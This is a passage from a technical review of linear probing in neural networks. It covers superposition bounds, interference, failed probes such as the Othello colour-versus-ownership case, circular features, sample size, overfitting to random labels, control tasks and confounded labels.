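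Their upper bound on the number of dimensions n needed for m features is of order k² log m, for fixed ε. The proof uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features add at most ε to any reading. Random directions can meet this condition. The chance that two of them overlap by more than μ falls off as exp(−nμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs, so n has to be of order (log m)/μ². Substituting μ = ε/k gives (k² log m)/ε². For fixed k and ε, the number of features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

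The lower bound on the layer size n is of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), which nearly matches the upper bound. A smaller layer fails because it limits the rank of the m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ·aⱼ, the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to read its own feature. The rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most n, because every entry is an inner product of vectors with n coordinates. Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank, so if n is too small, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k in size.

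One such entry adds little interference. But the same argument applies to any group of about m/(4k) features, so every group of that size contains a pair in which one probe responds too strongly to the other feature. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of connections a network needs for every group of a given size to contain one, and here it implies that there are very many such pairs. At least one probe must therefore overlap with 2k features by more than ε/k each, and at least k of these overlaps have the same sign. An input that activates exactly k of the features with same-sign overlaps produces interference above ε.

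The quadratic growth remains even if the probe only has to put every positive example above a threshold and every negative example below it. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for this setting, with features that are either on or off. The bound also covers probes followed by a ReLU or any other increasing function.

A non-linear decoder needs far fewer dimensions, of order k log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If two different lists of feature values, each with k active features, produced the same activation, the layer would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero values. With enough dimensions, random feature directions roughly preserve the length of every such list, so a nonzero difference can't map to zero, and each activation comes from only one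 list with k active features. Under a slightly stronger condition, that list also has the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that produce the activation, so an efficient algorithm can find it. The logarithm comes from the number of ways to choose k active features out of m, which grows roughly as (m/k)ᵏ.

A nonlinear decoder can work out which features are active on a given input and subtract their contributions, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights to every input.

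*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and non-linear methods need to recover a million features when 100 are active at once. With all constants in the formulas set to one, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. By these estimates, a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions has far more than non-linear recovery needs but far too few for linear recovery.

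The comparison shows how the two requirements grow, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions a layer of that size needs, because the constants matter a great deal. Garg and colleagues' proof gives explicit constants for the random construction in the upper bound, and with an allowed error of 0.5 the construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions. That is more than the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer dimensions. The lower bound holds only if ε > k^1.5 × √5/√m, which here means an allowed error above 2.2, more than twice the largest possible feature value. Garg and colleagues mainly consider cases where k is of the order of log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

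### Worst cases and ordinary inputs

These bounds are consistent with the earlier calculation for 4,096 neurons, in which a probe worked well with 100 active features. That calculation assumed the 100 features were a random selection, so their contributions mostly cancelled and left interference of about 0.16 against a signal of 1.

An adversary who knew the directions could choose much more damaging features. Among a million random directions, the 100 largest positive overlaps average about 0.06. Activating those 100 features together produces interference of about 6, and about eight well-chosen features are enough to push the score past 0.5 when the target is absent. A uniform guarantee has to cover such inputs, even if they never occur.

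*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a bound closer to the random case. It fixes the set of k active features in advance and draws the directions at random, independently of that set. With on the order of k log m dimensions, the probes then very likely read all m features accurately. The required number of dimensions grows linearly in k because random interference grows like √k, whereas worst-case interference grows like k.

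Vompa's proof shows that about 14,000 dimensions are enough for a million features with 100 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, compared with 2.2 million from the construction that covers every combination. Vompa also simulated layers with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials per setting. When failures were rare, a normal approximation to the interference gave a failure rate close to the observed one.

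Both kinds of guarantee cover all m features at once, which is more than a researcher with one probe needs. For one probe and randomly chosen active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/n). In a layer with 4,096 dimensions:

| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Inputs without the target that score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 3% |
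| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

With 1,000 active features, the probe also misses about 16% of the inputs that contain the target, and its AUROC is about 0.92. So the probe fails gradually, but it fails in the average case too, which would matter in a layer with 1,000 features active at once. However, nobody knows k or m for real layers.

No arrangement of directions could improve much on a random one for all features at once. If every probe responds to its own feature with exactly 1, the average squared overlap with the other features is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)) for m features in n dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that random directions practically reach this minimum. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is only 0.4% below the random value of 1/4,096.

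Some features can still suffer less interference than average, at the expense of others. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which training gives each sufficiently important feature its own dimension, lets less important ones share and drops the least important. If real networks do something similar, probes for properties that are important to the network's performance would suffer less interference than the average suggests. The theorems limit how well probes can read all the features together, so they don't rule out an accurate probe for a single feature such as "is in French".

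Learned directions appear to interfere with each other somewhat more than random ones do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from trained models. Of these, 24 held the feature directions of published sparse autoencoders, and 16 were the matrices through which a model's neurons write their output. In all 40, even the best linear readout had more interference than for the same number of random directions in the same dimension, with an average squared overlap 0.6% to 20% above the floor. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model came much closer to the floor, at 0.4% to 0.7% above it, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned.

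The worst case deteriorated more clearly. For each matrix, Borobia and colleagues computed how many features must be active before at least one of them can no longer be reliably detected by any weighted sum and threshold. The learned directions reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random ones. They stress that this result applies to the worst combination of feature values, not to typical use.

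Models also tend to make more mistakes when the learned directions for different concepts overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, measured the angles between the activations for separate concepts and used them to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong. In their first tests, on small models trained to carry out artificial commands such as "jump twice", accuracy was lowest on the commands whose concepts overlapped most. In large language models, the angles predicted failures on questions that chain two facts together and on factual questions in different languages. For example, a model was more likely to fail to recall a fact in a given language if the activation for the fact overlapped with the directions typical of that language.

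Lu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference, but their evidence is a correlation, and the rarity of some combinations in the training text could explain both the overlap and the errors. They also tested the models' answers, not probes. Still, the result makes it less plausible that the features active together on a real input are effectively random.

### A probe that is perfect in training and fails on a new combination

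A probe's weights depend on which features occur together in its training examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show how this can cause problems, using three features in a plane, at most two of which are active at once, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probe must decide whether feature 1 is above 1/2. Each training example contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The test examples contain features 1 and 3, which each appear in training but never together.

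If the three directions are again at 120° but a₁ is twice as long as the other two, then a₁/2 + a₂ + a₃ = 0. For any probe scaled so that w·a₁ = 1, the overlaps with features 2 and 3 add up to −1/2, so the probe can have zero overlap with one of them but not both.

The training data settle which one. Feature 1 occurs only with feature 2, so a perfect fit has w·a₂ = 0 and w·a₃ = −1/2:

s = f₁ − f₃/2

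With a threshold of 1/2, this probe makes no mistakes on the training data. When features 1 and 2 are active, the score is f₁. When features 2 and 3 are active, interference from feature 3 pushes the score below zero, which is on the correct side of the threshold.

When features 1 and 3 are active together, the same interference lowers the score of positive examples. An input with f₁ = 0.7 and f₃ = 0.8 scores 0.3, so the probe classifies it as negative. The probe misclassifies half of the positive examples this way but still classifies all the negative ones correctly, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy at other angles, in which all the errors are missed positives. They warn that if the threshold on feature 1 is a safety limit, the probe would classify some unsafe inputs as safe.

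On the new pair, the probe's AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. Interference has lowered the scores of positive and negative examples alike, so the ranking is mostly preserved, but accuracy is lower because the old threshold is now too high. Lowering the threshold to 1/4 would raise accuracy to 87.5%, but choosing that threshold would require labelled examples of the new combination.

Fitting the probe on all three pairs would help more. With overlaps of −1/4 for both features and a threshold of 3/8, the probe would be right on about 94% of the inputs in either pair that includes feature 1. It would no longer be perfect on features 1 and 2, because the unavoidable interference would be split between two features.

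### The larger experiments

Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated the test on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, stored along random directions in fewer dimensions than there were features. Each input had 10 active features, and the task was again to decide whether feature 1 was above 1/2. In training, whenever feature 1 was active, the other nine active features came from the first half of the feature list. In testing, feature 1 was always active and the other nine came from the second half.

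They compared several ways of reading the activations. The linear probe was a ridge regression fitted to the true feature values. Sparse coding searched, separately for each activation, for a few feature values that would rebuild it. The oracle version used the true feature directions, while another version had to learn them from unlabelled activations. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which replace the separate search with one fixed calculation for all inputs. To compare accuracy, they fitted the same kind of classifier to each method's output.

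The oracle was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations still contained the information and a non-linear method could extract it. With up to 500 features, sparse coding with learned directions reached 92% and the probe reached 83%. In a separate test with 100 features in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding reached 88% and the probe reached 68%.

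With more features, sparse coding no longer found the right directions, and its accuracy on new combinations fell below the probe's. At 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. Replacing their fixed calculation with a separate search for each input did not help much, because the directions they had learned were wrong.

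With 10,000 features, the probe's AUROC on the new combinations was still about 0.93. As in the plane, the ranking degraded less than the accuracy. But the probe's estimates of the 10,000 features correlated poorly with the true values (0.07 on average), as expected from the n/m limit on R².

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar features. The oracle avoids this failure, but it uses the true feature directions, which nobody knows for a real model. Among the methods that worked without those directions, the probe was the more accurate once there were thousands of features. The train-test split was also about as harsh as possible, since feature 1 never occurred in training with any of the features that accompanied it in the test.

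### What the tests on real models leave open

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran the methods on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used eight text-classification datasets, which include product reviews, news articles, short biographies and computer code, and measured accuracy on held-out texts.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
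| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with learned directions | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding scored about 0.2 percentage points higher than the probe on each model. On Gemma, it scored higher on six of the eight datasets. On Pythia, the gap is about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score (0.16 points). Differences this small give little reason to replace a probe with a method that solves an optimisation problem for every input.

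The real-model tests did not cover new combinations of concepts, because the held-out texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. It is therefore unknown how often probes on real models fail as the artificial ones did.

Mueller and colleagues' dense probes deteriorated only once the correlation between two concepts in the training data rose above about 0.5. But pairwise correlations can miss the kind of shift in the artificial test, where feature 1's correlation with every other feature was weaker than 0.5, yet it never occurred with half of them in training. A probe for French fitted only on news articles and then used on comments in computer code could have the same problem. A researcher can test for this by leaving all French code comments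 out of the fitting data, scoring them separately, and comparing both the AUROC and the accuracy at the original threshold. If only the accuracy drops, moving the threshold may be enough. If both drop, the weights no longer suit the new combination.

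## What a failed probe shows

A probe that scores near chance shows only that fitting found no weighted sum of activations that predicts this label, from these examples, at this layer and token. This doesn't disprove Premise 1, that the network stores the feature along a fixed direction, or prove that the layer has no information about the property. The property may be absent, but the network may also store it in a non-linear form, or the label may not match the variable the network uses. The researcher may have read the wrong layer or token, or fitted the probe on too few examples. Interference from overlapping directions can also lower the score, though in the cases worked out above it rarely lowered the AUROC to chance.

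### Two readable features and an unreadable combination

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron x is 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and neuron y is 1 if the text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common. A probe can predict either feature perfectly. Now let the label be the exclusive-or of x and y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b would have to satisfy four conditions:

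- French, no dog: w₁ + b > 0
- dog, not French: w₂ + b > 0
- neither: b < 0
- both: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights and bias satisfy all four conditions. The best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right. The AUROC is 0.5 for any weights, because the positive and negative scores are symmetric around the same midpoint. Logistic regression sets both weights to zero and assigns every case a probability of 0.5.

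Adding a neuron z that is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise solves the problem, because x + y − 2z then equals the exclusive-or on every input. A network can compute z as ReLU(x + y − 1), so a probe one layer later may succeed completely. Alain and Bengio explained the success of their probes at deeper layers in the same way.

Storing a feature as a distance from zero has the same effect. If a neuron is 0 for texts with some property, and +1 or −1 equally often for texts without it, every linear probe on that neuron has an AUROC of 0.5, even though the square of the neuron's value separates the two classes perfectly.

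### A mismatched label: the Othello network

The best-known failed probe of this kind was trained on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, giving it only the sequence of moves. Two players place black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses, so the colour of a tile depends on the history of the game. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

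Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by fitting probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer. Since about half the tiles are occupied on average, a probe that identified every empty tile but assigned colours at random would be wrong on about a quarter. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

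In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels, marking each occupied tile as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Error at the earliest layer probed | Error at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 37.8% | 25.0% |
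| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 36.6% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 9.1% | 0.4% |

A tile is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so colour is the negated exclusive-or of ownership and turn. The network stored ownership along a direction, but that direction corresponds to black on Black's turns and to white on White's turns. If the researchers had kept only positions with Black to move, colour and ownership would have been the same label, and a linear probe for colour would have worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the relative label suits this kind of network, which has to predict moves for Black and White alternately.

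Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, which a physical model might need to compute gravity. This counts as a linear representation if the researcher probes for the squared distance, but not if they probe for the distance itself. That mismatch would lower the probe's score only slightly, since a linear estimate of distance from its square has an R² of 0.94 when distances are spread evenly from zero upwards. A mismatched label pushes the score to chance when the relation between label and feature reverses on half of the examples, as it does with the player's turn.

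### Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one

Researchers often test for these problems by fitting a small non-linear probe to the same examples and comparing it with the linear probe on the same held-out data. A large gap, such as 25.0% against 1.3%, shows that the activations contain the information but no weighted sum of them extracts the label well.

A non-linear probe can succeed where a linear probe fails even if the network does not store the labelled property, because the probe can compute the property itself. In the exclusive-or example, a probe with two hidden neurons can compute x + y and ReLU(x + y − 1), then subtract twice the second from the first to get every answer right, even if the network never combines the two features. Similarly, in Othello, the non-linear probe could work out a piece's colour from whether it belonged to the player to move and whose turn it was.

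A more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself. The first layer of a language model contains almost all the information in the input text, so a probe as large as the model could in principle learn any property that the model computes later. Its success would be evidence about the probe and its training examples, not about the network. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples.

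Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by fitting both kinds of probe to a copy of the network with random weights. The linear probes had errors of 26.7% to 28.9% and the non-linear ones 25.4% to 26.4%. Since the non-linear probe could not reconstruct the board from a random network's encoding of the moves, the trained network must have done most of the computation. But the probe could still be performing one last step on features that training produced, as the relabelling later suggested.

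A gap is therefore a reason to look for a better label. One way is to split the examples by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, and fit a linear probe to each part. If both probes succeed and have roughly opposite weights, the label is probably the exclusive-or of that variable and something the network stores linearly.

### Features that fill more than one dimension

Some properties may need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, and irreducible otherwise. They searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder units with similar directions. In GPT-2, they found the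 days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, they found the same arrangement for days and months.

Whether a linear probe fails on such a circle depends on the label. Suppose seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A probe along Wednesday's direction scores 1 for Wednesday and 0.62 for its neighbours, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Wednesday perfectly. But if we number the days from 1 to 7, the best linear estimate of the number has an R² of only 0.66, because the numbers jump from 7 back to 1 between neighbouring points. For "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" the best probe is right on five days out of seven, against four for always answering no. (The layer's other dimensions might do better.)

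Engels and colleagues therefore reduce the activations to the five directions along which they vary most, then fit two linear outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. Premise 1 can hold for the cosine and sine even though it fails for the day's number.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models used the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly, respectively. The researchers then moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

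This shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't necessarily do the arithmetic there. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they inserted the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" while the model processed a question about months, it tended to answer February.

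The experiment by Feucht and colleagues also includes a failed probe with a known explanation. At the last token, a probe for the circle of answers did not work reliably until layers 22 to 25. Yet by layer 18, they could change the model's answer by replacing a small part of that token's activation. Layer 18 held the sum as an ordinary number, which linear probes could read as sines and cosines with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A researcher who probed only for a period of 12 would have missed the sum.

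*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes instead that the circle can arise without a two-dimensional feature. Its experiment compressed 10,000 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a word occurred in a passage, into 1,000 numbers. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and these correlations alone arrange the months in a circle in the raw word data. The circle remained after compression, and a linear decoder still recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98. When the compressed representation had enough dimensions, the month directions moved apart and the circle disappeared. The paper acknowledges that circles can also arise because a network needs sines and cosines, as in networks trained on modular addition.

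Probes for individual days or months should succeed under either account, so positions between the days are more informative. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, as it should if the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but steering along a direction outside it shifted the prediction by one to two hours. A probe for time of day restricted to the weekday circle would therefore find very little, although the same activation contains a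 direction for it.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states. This favours the rival account for weekdays, but they did not test where the circle came from. Other curves may be continuous. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), steering between points for colours or temperatures changed the model's output smoothly. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich decoded a spherical map of the night sky from models with around 100 billion parameters, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°.

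### Letting the probe choose the label

Finding such shapes is easier if the researcher doesn't have to guess the right label first. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which fits the label along with the weights. For the release year of a song, an ordinary probe predicts the year itself, while the Manifold Probe chooses a smooth function of the year, f, together with weights w and a constant b, so that w·h + b predicts f as closely as possible. It requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise a constant function would fit perfectly. It then looks for further functions uncorrelated with those already found. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function to estimate the direction that stores it, and the functions and directions together trace out a curve.

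Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States, fitting on half of each set. For release dates, the most readable function was almost the year itself, so an ordinary probe had already found the main feature. The other functions let a linear probe roughly separate the decades. For places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and many of the others picked out individual states.

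The method cannot help when a probe for a yes-or-no label fails, because every function of such a label is the same label rescaled and shifted. For Othello, it would need a richer concept, such as a tile's colour together with whose turn it is. Ownership is a function of that pair, so the method could find it.

### Reading the wrong token or layer

A language model can encode a property at one token and not at another. In *Character Information in Language Models* (November 2026), Acharya, Rimal and colleagues measured this for spelling in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed each word's own tokens in a sentence like 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' They also probed the last token of a prompt that asked about the word, where the model is about to answer. They compared each probe with a floor, the accuracy of the best predictor that used only simple facts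 about the word, such as its length or the letters it contains. When the probe was for length, the predictor was not given the length.

A probe for word length scored only 0.3 percentage points above the floor at the word's last token, but 38.3 points above it at the answer position, after three worked examples. Anyone who probed only the word would have concluded that these models hold no information about length beyond what the letters reveal. A model may not compute a word's length until a prompt requires it.

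A probe for the last letter of a word scored 31.4 points above the floor when it was applied to the word's last token. Averaging over all the word's tokens, a common shortcut, reduced this to 17.7 points. At the end of a sentence that did not ask for the letter, the probe scored almost no higher than the floor. The best layer also depended on the size of the model. When the prompt asked for the last letter, the signal at the answer position rose about a tenth of the way through every model, but the larger models had a second, much stronger rise in the later half. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether this late rise comes from new computation or from a change of format that suits a linear probe.

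In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A question placed after a word therefore cannot affect the word's vector, and a probe on that vector must fail on anything that only later text determines.

### Too few examples

A direction can exist and a small training set can still fail to find it. Take a layer with 4,096 neurons, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a property that shifts the activation by 2 along one direction. A probe that used the exact direction would have an AUROC of 0.92. A probe fitted by the difference of class means, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, would typically reach:

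| Labelled examples | AUROC on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 |

With 100 examples, the probe would look almost like a failure, because the combined errors in its 4,096 estimated weights outweigh the signal. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers will differ, but a researcher can plot the same curve by refitting the probe on growing subsets of the data. If the held-out score is still rising when the probe is trained on all the data, a low score is weak evidence about the layer.

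Modell warns that the Manifold Probe may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests first reducing the activations to the directions along which they vary most. This takes fewer examples but can discard a feature that causes little variation. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues took about 100,000 training samples to converge, in a network with only 512 dimensions.

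### When a low score is evidence of absence

A failed probe is stronger evidence that a feature is absent when the same procedure finds a comparable feature. If a probe for Italian fails, a researcher can fit one for French at the same layer and token, with the same number of examples and proportion of positives. If French scores 0.99 and Italian 0.52, a shortage of examples is probably not the cause. If both score near chance, the set-up is probably at fault. Repeating the comparison across layers and tokens, and with a small non-linear probe, then rules out most other explanations. It cannot rule out a mismatched label, because researchers can only test the labels they think of.

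A reliably low linear score is informative even when the network holds the information in another form. If the probe's AUROC is 0.5, no single neuron in the next layer can separate the two classes by responding more strongly to one of them, because that neuron also starts from a weighted sum of its inputs. The network needs at least one more step before it can use the property as a single direction.

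## What a high probe score shows about the labelled property

Premise 4 is that a probe fitted on labelled examples responds to the labelled property rather than to something that accompanies it. Polysemantic neurons do not undermine this premise, but the probe's output can still mix several properties, because fitting can select any direction that separates the labels. A probe may score well because it has fitted noise, memorised the labels of particular words, or detected a different property that usually occurs with the labelled one.

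### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe on 4,096 neurons can fit random labels on 1,000 texts perfectly. Unless one activation vector happens to be a weighted sum of the others, each text has a direction that gives 1 on that text and 0 on the other 999. Adding the directions of the "yes" texts and subtracting those of the "no" texts gives a probe that scores 1 on every "yes" and −1 on every "no". *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this construction to prove that random noise with at least as many dimensions as there are examples makes any labelling separable. Even with 8,194 examples in general position, a linear probe on 4,096 neurons could separate half of all possible labellings.

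Perfect training scores are also common on real activations. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that small training sets were linearly separable in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, showed that a high probe score can mean little. Frank fitted a ridge classifier to 48 prompts, half of them on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and got 100% training accuracy at every layer tested in nine language models. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, the classifier still reached 100% from the third layer onwards in Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions per layer.

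Frank divided the prompts into six parts, fitted the probe on five, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. On these held-out prompts, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the real labels gave 73% to 100% depending on the model.

Frank's classifier fit random labels perfectly despite an L2 penalty, but a penalty does make such a fit less likely to dominate. To fit random labels, a probe has to exploit the peculiarities of each example, which usually takes large weights. Small weights are enough to read a strong feature that many examples share. The strength of the penalty matters, and choosing it on the test data would leak information about the test labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which fits probes with 8,192 inputs to only 100 prompts, chooses the penalty by a second round of cross-validation inside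 the training data. It then shuffles the labels 200 times at each layer and repeats the entire procedure, which gives 200 scores from labels with no signal to compare with the real score.

If a researcher reports only the best layer, the shuffled runs have to include that choice too. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether answers to medical questions were correct had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622. Chance can produce such a score. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 30 independent layers would average about 0.62. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller.)

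The shuffling test is not enough to support that paper's conclusion that its probe detects correctness rather than some spurious structure. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and every property of the text, including any that merely accompany correct answers, so a probe that detects one of these would also pass. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) interprets the same test more carefully, as evidence that the score depends on the labels but not that it is free of other confounding.

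### Memorised words

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has memorised noise, but can fail to show that it has memorised words, because the same words usually occur in both the training and held-out sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

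| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | first | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones) from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. The linear probe was more selective, but it still predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly.

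Comparing layers by selectivity also gave a different result from comparing them by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's second layer were less accurate than probes on its first and hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is harder to do from the second.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn a task from activations only if they contain the relevant information. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between activations and labels, which is the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this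 quantity, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so restricting a probe only makes the estimate worse. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" acknowledges that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the network. The paper therefore compares BERT, a widely used language model at the time, with simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations had the higher estimated information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The paper concludes that researchers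 should define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of activations can extract the labelled property. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the word identities a probe memorises are real information in the activations, but Hewitt and Liang are also right that a high score on real tags may come from that information alone.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction and argued that their control tasks are equivalent to the baselines of Pimentel and colleagues. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how short a message can convey the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalises more complex probes and does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned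 whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. The table supports this doubt, because the same kind of linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from one layer and 65.2% from the next. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily words can be recognised from a layer's activations.

Control tasks are still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity instead of raw scores to follow 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity controls only for memorised words, because the control task gives each word a random tag. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

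A simpler safeguard is to split the data by word, so that no test word occurs in training. A probe then cannot learn the random tags of the test words, and it can predict their real tags only by generalising. For probes on whole texts, the equivalent is to keep all texts about one person, or by one author, on the same side of the split.

### A property that accompanies the label

Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, and neuron 2 is 3 for recipes and 0 for everything else. If every French text in the training set is a recipe and no English text is, the labels for "is in French" and "is a recipe" are identical, so a probe trained on either gets the same weights. With logistic regression and an L2 penalty, or with the difference of class means, these weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. With weights of 1 and 3, the probe classifies held-out texts from the same collection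 perfectly, but it gives a French news article a score of 1 and an English recipe a score of 9.

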